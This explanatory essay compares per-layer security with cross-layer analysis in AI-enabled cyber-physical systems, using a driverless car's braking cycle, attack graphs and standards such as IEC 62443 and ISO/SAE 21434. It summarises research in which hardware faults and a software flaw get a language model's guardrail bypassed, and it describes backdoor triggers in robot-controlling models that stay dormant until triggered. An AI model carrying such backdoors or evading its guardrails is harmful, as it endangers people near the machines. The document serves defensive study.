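# How attacks and failures cross layers in AI-enabled cyber-physical systems, and whether single-layer security detects them

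## Learning components, layers and security checks in a cyber-physical system

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control a physical process. Examples include power grids, factory robots, chemical plants and modern cars. Many of these systems now contain learning components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer, such as a car's object detector or the language model that turns a request into a robot's movements. An error in such a system can cause a physical movement, and restoring a backup cannot undo physical damage such as a crashed car.

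Engineers mostly secure these systems one part at a time, and the people who protect a sensor's code rarely also test the trained models that use its data. Researchers disagree about whether this lets attacks that cross from one part to another go undetected, and about what to do if it does.

### One braking cycle

A driverless car is travelling at 40 mph, about 18 metres a second, towards a car that has stopped in its lane. Its lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, which gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras add colour and lettering. Radar adds the speed of objects and still works in rain or fog that obscures a camera's view. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes these roles for the sensors in the company's own driverless cars.

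Inside the lidar, a small processor runs firmware, the software built into a device, to filter the echoes and pack them into a point cloud. Middleware, which passes messages between programs, then carries the point cloud and the camera images to the perception software. In the design that Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes, a trained network merges the camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, which should include the stopped car. Another trained part predicts what other road users will do and proposes a trajectory, which a separate onboard layer checks. The controller turns the accepted trajectory into a brake command. In the example, the command reaches the brake unit over the Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared pair of wires that Bosch released in 1986. All vehicles today use CAN, according to *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025).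 CAN has no master, so any attached computer may broadcast when the wires are idle.

The brakes slow the car, so the next lidar sweep measures a scene that the last decision has changed. An error in one cycle therefore also alters the input to the next.

Processing delays increase the distance a vehicle travels before it stops. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports measurements from a full-size test vehicle whose lidar made ten sweeps a second. The vehicle took an average of 522 milliseconds to get from perception to decision, during which a car at 40 mph travels a little over nine metres. Message passing accounted for 369 of those milliseconds. A faster way of moving the data cut the total to 290 milliseconds and shortened the emergency stop by about four metres. The change in middleware therefore altered the stopping distance without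 an attacker or any change to a trained model.

Some vehicles do not divide the work this way. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers "end-to-end" designs, in which a single network turns raw sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. This removes the boundary between perception and control, which is one of the places where an engineer could put a check.

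### Five layers and their local checks

We divide the car into five layers to examine which attacks and failures each check can catch. Each layer has a usual local check, a test that reads only that layer's data and accepts or rejects it by that layer's rules.

| Layer | In the example | Usual local check |
|---|---|---|
| Physical process, sensors and actuators | The road, the stopped car, lidar, cameras, radar, brakes | Residual test |
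| Hardware and firmware | Processors and built-in code in the lidar, the brake unit and the main computer | Signature on the code |
| Network and middleware | The CAN wires and the message-passing software | Message authentication |
| Learning components | Trained perception, prediction and planning | Input and output checks on the model |
| Control | Software that turns a trajectory into brake and steering commands | Command limits |

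Other papers divide the system differently. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four layers: physical interaction; system and middleware; algorithm and decision; and cloud, edge and data. It puts perception, planning and motion control in one layer and maps, fleet data and remote updates in another, and it states that other divisions are possible. *SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid robots, uses seven layers, the top one for interaction with people. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) uses twelve attack surfaces. The number of attacks counted as "cross-layer" therefore depends partly on how the layers are defined. For example, an error that passes from the object detector to the controller crosses a boundary in the five-layer scheme but stays inside one layer in *From bits to atoms*.

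The local checks are sound engineering, but each depends on assumptions it cannot test. The residual test is the simplest example. A model of the car predicts what the sensors should report, such as how quickly the wheels should be slowing when the brakes are on at a known pressure. The residual is the difference between the sensor reading and the prediction. The detector in *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) squares and scales the residual, averages it over a short window and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Designers set the threshold to keep false alarms at a tolerable rate. The test assumes that false data will fit the model badly. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026), a study of power grids, finds that most detectors of this kind make this assumption. An attacker who knows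 the model well enough can forge readings that agree with it.

The manufacturer signs a device's firmware, and the device runs only code with a valid signature. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, point out that the signature proves where the code came from, but not what it does. A supplier's compromised code can still be validly signed. Calibration tables also affect what a sensor reports, but the signature often does not cover them. The main computer may have strong start-up protection while the lidar has none, in which case the driving software accepts the point cloud without evidence of which code produced it.

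The network check in turn depends on sound firmware. AUTOSAR SecOC, an industry specification for messages inside vehicles, attaches an authentication code to each message, along with part of a freshness value that lets the receiver reject replays of old messages. It does not encrypt the messages. According to *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026), the code and the freshness value must share eight bytes with the message on classic CAN, so some profiles send only 24 or 28 bits of the code, although the specification cites 64 as sufficient. The short code is a smaller problem than SecOC's dependence on the security of each unit. Breier and Hou (2026) note in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that SecOC and similar schemes rely on every unit keeping its keys secret and on nobody being able to bypass its start-up and update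 checks. Authentication also does not check whether a command is safe. Feng and colleagues review attacks on robots in which a message follows every format and protocol rule but contains a command that is unsafe for the machine's actual position or timing.

The checks for learning components are newer and more varied. *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier to detect inconsistencies between overlapping camera views or between successive images, which manipulation often introduces. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists other checks, including tests of whether an input resembles the training data, and monitors that compare a proposed trajectory with the predicted motion of nearby road users and switch to a fallback controller if the two conflict. A consistency check like the one in *AD²* depends on receiving the images as the cameras took them, in the right order. If compromised camera firmware altered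 every view in a matching way, the classifier would have few inconsistencies to detect.

The last checks are command limits, which bound speed, acceleration, steering or the distance to a person. Their reliability depends on how accurately the car estimates its surroundings. If perception fails to detect the stopped car, the controller's data show a clear road, and a command to hold 40 mph breaks no limit. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) explains that adaptive controllers need accurate estimates of the system's state, which depend on trustworthy sensors and reliable communication. Timing also matters, because a controller's design may assume that measurement and action stay synchronized, while a busy processor can run the tasks in a different order.

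### Compound attacks

A single-layer security model is a threat model, defence or detector that considers one layer and assumes that the others behave correctly. Layered defence puts separate protections at several layers so that each can stop an attack that got past the others. A car with signed firmware, authenticated messages and command limits has a layered defence even if the three teams responsible never compared their assumptions. Cross-layer analysis is a way of studying a system, not a protection built into it. The analyst follows an attack or a fault from its entry point through several layers to its physical effect. The ordered steps form an attack chain, which *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* recommends recording as entry, propagation and consequence.

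A compound attack causes harm that depends on weaknesses or assumptions in two or more layers. An attack on one layer is not compound just because its effects spread to others. For example, Hallyburton and Pajic put dormant malware into a lidar and triggered it on a real autonomous vehicle, leaving the cameras, the network and the main computer untouched. When the malware cut off the point cloud, the vehicle made an emergency stop. This was a single-layer attack because every other part did what its designers intended when a sensor fails.

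In another run, the malware removed the echoes of an obstacle, and the vehicle drove into it. The attacker had again compromised only the lidar, but this time that alone was not enough to cause the harm. The cameras were working and the vehicle combined their data with the lidar's, but the researchers judged the result consistent with software that relied heavily on lidar for the shape of obstacles. The crash came from a weakness in one layer and a misplaced assumption in another, which makes the attack compound in a weak sense.

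In a stricter sense, a cross-layer attack must exploit a flaw in each of several layers. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) gives an example. A group of units shares one secret key, and an attacker tampers with the entertainment unit during a firmware update. The other units then accept its messages as coming from the legitimate controller, because the shared key produces a valid authentication code. If the update check had worked, the shared key would have done no harm. If each sender had to prove its own identity, the attacker could still interfere with the entertainment unit's own functions, such as music playback, but could not pass its messages off as the controller's.

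The weak and strict senses of "compound" should be kept separate. Almost every layer relies on the data it receives, so nearly any successful sensor attack is compound in the weak sense. The claim that single-layer security misses compound attacks is then almost true by definition. In the strict sense, evidence could refute the claim.

### Three meanings of "miss"

"Miss" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the risk analysis omits the attack, that the defence does not prevent it, or that the detector does not flag it.

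Risk analysis can lose an attack without anyone forgetting it. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, gives three example methods for rating how feasible an attack path is, and Breier and Hou show that two of them rate every path that needs physical access as "very low", whatever the device. For one method the arithmetic is short. The score is

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U,

where the factors stand for the attack vector, the complexity, the privileges required and the involvement of a user. For physical access V is 0.20, and the other three multiply to 0.556 at most, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. An open debugging port in front of a key that a whole fleet shares therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a specially evaluated chip. The remaining method can give the same physical path any of the four ratings, depending on who the attacker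 is and what is already public. Such a path is on the list, strictly speaking, but at a rank where few firms would spend money on it.

A failure of prevention is different. In the entertainment unit example, the network check ran correctly but let the message through. Serag and colleagues reviewed 150 papers on CAN security and found that some defences look effective only because their designers assumed a weaker attacker. They also found 88 defence papers mainly about message integrity and five mainly about availability, which means keeping messages flowing. An authentication code doesn't help if the brake unit never receives the command.

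Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 approaches to stopped cars and an attacker interferes with 10 of them. A detector with 90 per cent recall flags nine and misses one. If its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 normal approaches, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a case. A detector that runs on every lidar sweep, ten times a second, makes 36,000 tests an hour, and at 1 per cent it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Designers can raise the detection threshold to reduce false alarms, but this lowers recall.

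Even good recall does not establish whether the car is safe, because the car travels nine metres if an alarm comes half a second late, while an undetected attack may do no damage if the brakes still work. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* recounts Urbina and colleagues' proposal to compare detectors by the damage an undetected attacker can still do at a given false-alarm rate.

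### Two positions

One view is that defenders have to analyse whole attack chains, because the dangerous errors lie in what one layer assumes about another. Feng and colleagues argue that assessing cybersecurity and functional safety in isolation can overlook these interactions. The opposing view is that it does more good to strengthen each layer and place an independent safeguard before the actuators, which can refuse a dangerous command without anyone knowing how the command arose. Waymo's onboard validation layer is similar, but the company describes it as AI-based, whereas proponents of this view usually have a simpler mechanism in mind. The positions overlap, since Feng and colleagues also want runtime safeguards, and the remaining disagreements are largely empirical. One is how often an error in a learning component carries through to a physical action, and whether faults in timing,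 networks and firmware really do pass every local check. Another is how much a detector confined to one layer can pick up, and whether data from other layers would raise its recall without overwhelming operators with false alarms. A third is whether a final safeguard stops what the detectors miss.

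## The case for analysing attack chains across layers

The case for cross-layer analysis starts from a point of logic. A local check accepts some behaviours and rejects the rest. An attack or a fault gets past a layered defence when every check accepts it, so what gets past is the overlap of all the accepted sets. If A₁, A₂ and so on stand for the accepted sets, and S for the behaviours that are safe for the whole system, the defence works when

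A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ⊆ S.

Testing the checks one at a time shows that each accepts what its designers intended, but not that the overlap lies inside S. If separate teams wrote the checks, there may be no team responsible for testing the overlap.

### Two checks that both work

Suppose the car from the braking example is travelling at 18 metres a second and can slow by 6 metres a second every second. It needs 18² / (2 × 6) = 27 metres to stop. The network check accepts distance readings up to half a second old. The command limit lets the car hold its speed as long as the reported distance to the stopped car is at least 27 metres.

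A lidar reading that puts a stopped car 30 metres ahead arrives half a second old. The network check accepts the reading because it is recent enough, and the command limit accepts the speed because 30 metres is more than the 27 the car needs to stop. But the car has moved nine metres since the lidar took the reading, so the real gap is 21 metres. Even if the car now brakes as hard as it can, it hits the stopped car at about 8.5 metres a second, or 19 mph. Neither check malfunctioned, but neither considers the age of the data and the distance together.

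Holding speed is safe only if d − 18t ≥ 27, where d is the reported distance and t is the age of the reading. Two separate thresholds can enforce this if they are cautious enough. With the half-second rule unchanged, a command limit of 36 metres is sufficient, but the car then also brakes for a fresh reading of 30 metres, when it could safely hold speed. Local checks can therefore be enough, and the finished car may contain no other kind, but whoever chooses the 36-metre limit has to know about the half-second rule in another layer.

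A hazard of this kind can arise without any defective part. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory on machines that act on their surroundings, makes this point, citing Leveson's 2004 work on accident analysis. In one of its examples, an obstruction stops a robot joint before it reaches its target position, so the controller keeps driving the motor harder. Without further protection, the motor can overheat or the transmission can break, even though the controller and the motor both work as designed.

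### Describing a chain

Feng and colleagues use this logic to describe attacks. They see the main risk as a broken "contract" between modules, meaning a failure in what one module relies on another to provide. A semantic contract breaks when perception scores well on its own accuracy measure but gets something wrong that the planner needs. A temporal contract breaks when messages are correctly formed but describe different moments, as in the example of the old distance reading. A physical contract breaks when a disturbance in a clock or a microcontroller appears several levels up as an ordinary software error, with nothing to indicate the cause. They also cite studies in which small delays in perception or planning pushed a robot off course without activating its fail-safe.

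They then name four ways in which a small abnormality grows: data-flow, control-flow, timing and feedback amplification. They do not define them separately, but the braking example suggests a reading of each:

- **Data flow.** The object list omits the stopped car, and every program that uses the list inherits the omission.
- **Control flow.** The error sends the software down a different branch, so that it stays in normal driving when it should have switched to a fallback.
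- **Timing.** One late task makes the next task late as well.
- **Feedback.** The car's movement carries the error into the next lidar sweep.

The system can then go on working from a picture of the world that is consistent and false.

Feng and colleagues use five dimensions to record an attack. The table below applies them to one of the six chains they list, in which an attacker corrupts the remote updates that a manufacturer sends to its robots.

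| Dimension | In the update chain |
|---|---|
| Entry point | The manufacturer's trusted update service |
| Propagation path | From the cloud into the robot's firmware or trained model, and from there into its local decisions |
| Coupling interface | Installation, when a remote file becomes trusted control or decision logic |
| Physical consequence | Unsafe movements |
| Stealth or persistence | The altered model stays on the robot and performs normally until a particular scene triggers it |

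For this chain, they list signed updates, protection against reinstalling an old version, trials in a sandbox or a simulated copy of the robot, and a check after installation of what the robot is running. Comparing these with the table shows where each one stops working. Signatures have the same limit here as on firmware. A signature check would pass a model that the manufacturer signed without knowing that someone had poisoned the training data. A trial in simulation would reveal the poisoning only if it included the triggering scene.

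The coupling interface is the most useful of the five entries, because a corruption must get through it to do any harm. One experiment that Feng and colleagues review tested hidden triggers in a language model that controls a robot. Triggers matched to the format of the robot's commands carried through to its movements, but triggers phrased in ordinary language did not reliably do so. An analyst who examined only the corrupted model would have rated the two kinds of trigger the same.

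### Defences that interfere with one another

Bulusu's *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) reaches a similar position by studying resilience, a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably under both accidents and attacks. It classifies each disturbance by its origin, the layer where it appears and its effect, which may be a wrong value, wrong timing or a mismatch between the model and the machine. It concludes that "local correctness does not guarantee global safety" when the parts depend closely on each other.

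The mismatch case is instructive because every reading and every message in it can be genuine. A drone takes on a load, or an attacker alters the load, and the controller keeps the settings that suited the lighter machine. Bulusu gives the general form with matrices, and a version with single numbers shows the effect. Let x be the drone's tilt error. Uncorrected, the error at the next step would be a × x, and the controller removes k × x of it, so that

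next error = (a − k) × x.

If a is 1.0 and k is 0.5, the error halves at every step. If the load raises a to 1.6 and k stays at 0.5, the error grows by 10 per cent at every step and is about eleven times as large after 25 steps. During the first steps, every sensor value and command is well within its limits.

Bulusu claims that monitors which check values will not react until the drone is close to losing control. A residual test might do better. The old model predicts 0.5x and the drone produces 1.1x, so the residual is 0.6x. This is tiny at first but grows with the error. Whether the alarm comes early enough depends on the threshold and the noise. The example is therefore stronger evidence against range checks than against single-layer detection in general.

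Bulusu argues that protections in a layered defence can interfere with each other. A controller built to tolerate disturbances can hide the symptoms of a failing sensor, which gives the fault time to spread. A detector that keeps learning from recent data can start to treat a slow, deliberate drift as normal. A monitor takes time to run, and the delay reduces the margin that the controller relies on. In the braking example, a monitor that added a tenth of a second to each reading would use up 1.8 metres. Adding another protective layer can therefore make a system less safe, and testing the new layer alone would not reveal this.

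Bulusu does not measure how often any of this happens, and some of the review's references are unreliable. For example, the review supports its description of BlueBox, a safety controller for vehicles, with a 2003 paper whose title concerns intrusion detection on host computers. The review is more useful for its reasoning than as a guide to what other researchers have found.

### Attack graphs with physical states

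An attack graph is a map of the steps open to an attacker. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, define a step by the facts that must hold before it, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. If s is the set of facts that hold now, a step is available when all its preconditions are in s, and taking it produces

s′ = (s \ removed) ∪ added.

An attack chain is then a sequence of steps in which each step's preconditions are met by the time it is taken. A precondition can be a fact about the physical process, such as "the outlet valve is closed", or about a computer, such as "the attacker controls the workstation". An attack graph joins cyber steps to physical states by including both kinds of precondition.

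Consider a water tank with room for another 3,000 litres. Its pump can add 200 litres a minute and its outlet can remove 250.

| Step | What must hold beforehand | What then holds |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker reaches the plant network | A compromised office computer; a link between the office and the plant | Control of an operator's workstation |
| The attacker changes the pump setting | Control of the workstation | The pump runs without stopping |
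| The level rises | The pump runs without stopping; the outlet is closed for cleaning | The tank is full after 15 minutes |
| The tank overflows | The tank is full; no float switch cuts off the pump | A flood |

A graph of the network alone contains only the first two rows and ends when the attacker controls the pump, so it can't show that the attack's effect depends on the day. On most days the outlet drains faster than the pump fills and the attack only wastes electricity, but on a cleaning day, when staff close the outlet, it floods the building. The cleaning rota determines which of these happens, and no database of software vulnerabilities would list it. The longer graph also shows more places where the defender could break the chain. For example, the defender could fit a float switch or require staff to disconnect the pump before they close the outlet, and neither would require a change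 to the network.

Researchers have built graphs like this for some years. *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* (2026), which deals with industrial control systems, describes A2G2V, a tool that automatically lists feasible attack sequences. Its developers demonstrated it on water treatment. Cyber-physical attack graphs, a later type, explicitly model physical actions alongside cyber ones. A third type uses alerts and other observations to update the probability that an attacker has reached a given state. Podder and colleagues also include the safety procedures that operators follow after a fault, since these can open a route for the attacker.

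### Evidence from compound AI systems

The clearest recent demonstration that weaknesses at different layers can be combined comes from outside cyber-physical systems, in research on compound AI systems. These are chains of language models, databases and software tools that together answer a request. ("Compound" describes the system, not the attack.) In a 2024 review, *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues observed that researchers often studied attacks on the models, the software and the hardware separately. They argued that combining attacks across layers requires weaker assumptions about the attacker. An attack that needs privileged access seems unlikely when an analyst rates it alone, but much less so if an ordinary software flaw supplies the access.

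The group's later paper, *Cascade* (2026), tests this on a chain with two protections in front of the model that writes the answer. An optional stage rewrote incoming requests, which tends to spoil carefully worded attacks, and a guardrail model blocked harmful requests. The researchers used a conventional software flaw to disable the rewriting stage and a hardware fault to alter the guardrail's copy of the request in memory. The answering model's own copy remained intact, and a known kind of adversarial text then got the model to comply.

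This is a compound attack in the strict sense, and it has the same structure as the two checks on the car. The guardrail correctly classified the text in its own memory. The design depended on the answering model receiving the same text, which neither model could verify.

Depending on the type of memory fault, the altered request got past the guardrail in 72 to 94 per cent of cases. The last stage succeeded for 82 per cent of prompts. Banerjee and colleagues took the probability of causing the memory fault, 97 or 99 per cent, from other groups' hardware experiments. Multiplying these three rates gives an overall success rate of 57 to 77 per cent. This range is an estimate, not a count of complete attacks. It assumes that the stages are independent and leaves out the chance of failing to disable the rewriting stage. The attacker must also know how the system is built and run programs on the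 same physical machine as the target.

For a car or a chemical plant, the result supports the argument about structure but little else. The compound AI system was software, and its harmful output was text. It controlled no physical process, so it had no momentum, brakes or residual to monitor. The experiment therefore can't show whether a physical system's controller would have absorbed the error or a final safeguard would have blocked it.

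### Weak points and replies

Much of this literature is classification. Feng and colleagues describe their three main chains as "illustrative rather than taxonomic" and reconstruct their worked examples from experiments that others published. Bulusu grades research coverage of each type of disturbance as high, moderate or low, by judgement rather than by count. Such works establish that chains across layers are possible and provide a vocabulary for them. They do not show how many dangerous chains a typical system contains, or how many of them a competent team would find by working through one layer at a time.

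A direct test would have two teams analyse the same system, one layer by layer and the other by following whole chains, and compare the hazards they found. The closest evidence here is a comparison of models in *Safety Graph*, where a search of a simulated chemical plant reached the worst failure only after the researchers added the safety procedures to the model. This comparison covers only one plant, and the researchers who modelled it also proposed the method.

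Proponents agree that measurement is needed. Feng and colleagues want tests of attacks on perception to establish whether they change planning and control, and tests of attacks on middleware to establish their physical consequences. They also want evaluations to record how far an error travelled, where something stopped it and whether the system recovered. Proponents can also argue that a method for finding design errors is worth using even without a count of past attacks. For example, the two checks on the car were wrong before anyone attacked it, and one line of arithmetic was enough to show this.

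A more practical objection is that the models may be too large to search. A model with n true-or-false facts has up to 2ⁿ states, so 30 facts allow more than a billion. Podder and colleagues prove that finding a path through their kind of graph is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice their search did much better than the worst case, taking 0.8 seconds on the test plant, which had 19 attack nodes and 32 faults. Doubling the length of the path multiplied the time by about eight, and the practical limit was around 5,000 steps in half an hour. At that rate, a path of 10,000 steps would take about four hours and one of 20,000 steps more than a day. Those times are tolerable for offline analysis, and the researchers suggest splitting very large systems into smaller graphs.

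The graphs stay this small partly because they leave things out. A true-or-false fact can record that the outlet is closed, but not that the operator has 15 minutes to notice. *Safety Graph* covers only known vulnerabilities, and its analysis has to be rerun after each patch or configuration change. Any path the search finds is therefore a candidate that should be tested on a simulator or test rig, as Podder and colleagues did with theirs. If the search finds no path, the real system may still have one that the model leaves out.

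According to *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS*, A2G2V and the cyber-physical attack graphs both need explicit knowledge of the system and the attacks in advance. The hardest question is who can supply it. For a single test plant, Podder and colleagues needed the network configuration, penetration test results, fault analyses and safety manuals with about 190 safety steps. The descriptions also have to use the same terms. If the network team writes "controller reachable" and the safety team writes "controller online", the program treats these as unrelated facts and may miss the path that connects them, so experts have to reconcile the wording by hand. In a car, the information is also spread among suppliers, who may not want to share details of their firmware.

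Proponents have three partial answers. The first is to reuse documents that engineers already write. *A model based approach for assessing the security of cyber-physical systems* translates system designs in SysML, a standard modelling language for engineers, into input for an existing attack-graph tool. In a demonstration on an autonomous ventilation system, it identified a denial-of-service attack on an industrial communication protocol. The second is to use software to extract facts from reports. Podder and colleagues did this with a small language model and had experts validate all its output. The third, used in *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS*, is to infer the dependencies from evidence in the running plant. This requires less work from experts, but it comes too late to help with the original design.

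Finally, the proponents reply that the opposing position requires the same knowledge. *Physical AI* accepts that a model's wrong output need not cause harm if an independent safeguard can block it. But the safeguard must then take some other action, and the right one depends on the machine's physical state. Cutting the power can topple a balancing humanoid robot or make a robot arm drop its load. So the designer of even a simple safeguard has to know what the machine may be holding when the power goes off.

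## The case for securing each layer and keeping an independent safeguard

The case for strong separate layers is that their designers don't need to predict every attack. The designer of a safeguard, for example, has to know the machine but not how an attacker might get into it. Attackers can combine weaknesses in more ways than any team can list, but many of the combinations rely on a few familiar steps, such as forging a message, installing altered code or using an account with too many permissions. Blocking one of those steps stops every combination that depends on it, including those nobody has modelled.

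### Breaking one link

If pᵢ is the attacker's chance of completing step i once the earlier steps have worked, the chance of completing a chain of k steps is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

If an attack requires five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 33 per cent of the time. A control that cuts the chance of success at any one step to 10 per cent reduces this to 4 per cent, and its designer does not need to know anything about the other four steps.

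By this reasoning, compound attacks in the strict sense should be easier to stop than simple ones, because each needs flaws in several layers. Either of two fixes would have stopped the attack through the entertainment unit, described earlier, and engineers could have made either one without foreseeing the combined attack. The first is a working update check. The second is least privilege, the rule that each part gets only the permissions its job requires, since an entertainment unit doesn't need a key that can produce the controller's messages.

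The product describes only one chain, though, and attackers can choose among several. Blocking a step prevents the harm only if every route to the harm uses that step. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026) gives an example based on a Siemens security blueprint for water treatment plants. The blueprint divides the network into an office network, a buffer zone, a zone for remote controllers and a zone for the main process controllers. One firewall separates the office from the buffer, and another separates the buffer from the controllers. When the researchers removed a vulnerability in the first firewall from their model, no path remained from outside networks to the process controllers. Patching that vulnerability would require no knowledge of water treatment.

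The same work includes a less common attack that starts at a controller, which a firewall at the edge of the network can't stop because the attacker is already behind it. The researchers also found the decisive link by drawing an attack graph, the method that advocates of cross-layer analysis recommend. Those who favor securing each layer separately can reply that patching the outer firewall was ordinary advice long before then.

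Separate layers are also easier to manage. A firmware team can specify that a device runs only code with a valid signature, test this and take responsibility for the result. Nobody can run a comparable test to show that no harmful chain exists, and even an attack graph cannot prove this. A car contains roughly 140 to 200 electronic control units (Ebrahimi, Striessnig et al., 2022, *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*). A carmaker can require the same property of every unit without asking suppliers to reveal their designs, which avoids much of the difficulty of gathering the information an attack graph needs.

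### Zones and conduits in IEC 62443

The most developed version of this approach is IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial automation that the energy sector has also adopted. The standards divide a system into zones, which are groups of assets with common security requirements, and conduits, which are groups of communication channels that connect zones. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) recommends putting the strongest controls at the boundaries between zones, so that an attacker who has compromised the corporate office cannot easily move on to a substation's control room.

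Under part 3-2 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), a plant owner first defines the system under consideration, which includes everything needed for a complete automation solution, and makes an initial assessment of its risk. The owner then divides the system into zones and conduits, putting business computers and control equipment in different zones and keeping safety-related equipment separate too. If the initial risk is more than the owner will tolerate, the owner assesses each zone and conduit in detail, covering threats, vulnerabilities, consequences and existing countermeasures. The owner also records the assumptions behind the design and approves the result.

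Each zone or conduit gets a target security level, which is a list of seven numbers from 1 to 4, one for each of the series' basic requirements: authentication, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response and availability. A higher number means the zone or conduit should withstand a stronger adversary. IEC gives the example of (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3) for a zone where confidentiality matters much less than system integrity. Older equipment that cannot meet a requirement directly may rely on a compensating measure. IEC's certification scheme covers both components and whole control systems.

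*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) points out that a target level does not tell an engineer which messages a conduit should let through, and cites earlier researchers who found the guidance on building conduits thin. It separates the decision about whether a conduit recognises the sender from the decision about whether that sender may give that command. The second decision matters more for compound attacks, because an attacker who has stolen a valid identity passes the first.

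The standard covers more than a single layer, since its initial assessment examines the whole system before anyone divides it into zones. A zone can also span several layers of the five-layer scheme, because its members may share only a function, a location or a responsible organisation. A robot cell, for example, could form one zone that contains sensors, firmware, a trained model and a controller. The conduit would filter traffic entering and leaving the cell, but an error could still pass from the model to the controller inside it. A plant owner can prevent this by giving the model its own zone, provided that someone has recognised that the boundary between model and controller is worth guarding.

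### Requirements for vehicle makers

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles* (2021), covers a vehicle's electronics from concept to decommissioning. It does not prescribe a particular technology, but it requires carmakers and suppliers to agree who is responsible for which security work, and it sets final validation at the vehicle level rather than the component level.

Ebrahimi and colleagues explain its risk analysis, which works roughly as follows for the braking example:

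1. The analyst names an asset, here the braking function, and a damage scenario, such as a collision because the brakes did not respond.
2. The damage gets an impact rating for safety, finance, operation and privacy.
3. A threat scenario states what could cause the damage, for instance forged brake messages.
4. One or more attack paths list the steps that lead there from a point an attacker can reach.
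5. The feasibility of the path and the impact together give a risk value, and the carmaker decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

Tracing the attack path in the fourth step is a form of cross-layer analysis. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that earlier automotive methods focused on single vehicles or sensitive components and often neglected such paths, and that the standard prescribed path analysis for this reason. They also found in 2022 that the threat-modelling methods in use still listed isolated threats, ignoring how the vehicle's parts connect. The critics' complaint was therefore fair about practice at that time, though not about the standard.

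Using the standard is voluntary, but approval under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is a legal matter in the countries that apply the regulation. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess the vehicle's individual elements and the interactions between them and with external systems. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done a full assessment or has not protected the vehicle against the risks it identified.

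Enforcement is weaker than the wording suggests. The authority reviews the risk assessment on paper and tests only a sample of the security measures, focusing on risks rated high. A carmaker can examine a compound path that needs physical access and rate it "very low" under one of the feasibility methods described earlier, which makes an independent test of that path less likely.

### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

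Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure and mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

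The agencies warn that adding AI to a plant makes it more complex and can open new routes for attack, and that the AI may respond too slowly for real-time control. They advise operators to test AI as they would any other new equipment, first away from the live plant. They prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network to the AI, without giving the AI a standing connection back in. This puts the broken-link argument into practice, because an attacker who takes over the model cannot use it to reach the machinery. The design suits a model that predicts when a generator needs maintenance, but not one that controls the generator, because that model needs some way to send commands.

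The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. Where AI changes the control logic, it calls for safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or similar triggers that give people a chance to intervene. CISA and its partners also warn that oversight weakens when false alarms distract operators and when people who rely on AI lose the skill to run the plant by hand. The time available to react also limits oversight. The operator of the water tank described earlier had 15 minutes to notice the rising level. If a person took a second and a half to react in the car example, the car would travel 27 metres in that time, which is the full distance it needs to stop.

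A fail-safe design should let operators bypass or replace the AI and return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output may become before the plant switches over. The agencies state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also say that adding AI inevitably creates new failure states for the whole system, which safety procedures and incident plans must include. Following that advice requires operators to examine more than the model.

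Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that some operators are now moving AI from supporting roles into control, while pressure from boards and investors shortens testing. The agencies had urged caution about this move. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and so has an interest in the warning. Lee's advice to keep the ability to operate without AI matches the agencies'.

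All of these documents address more than one layer, so the standards, like the researchers, consider interactions between layers. They combine analysis of the whole system with separate protections that specific people must build and maintain. They largely leave it to engineers to work out how to show that those protections do not fail together.

### The arithmetic of independence

If three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their misses are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

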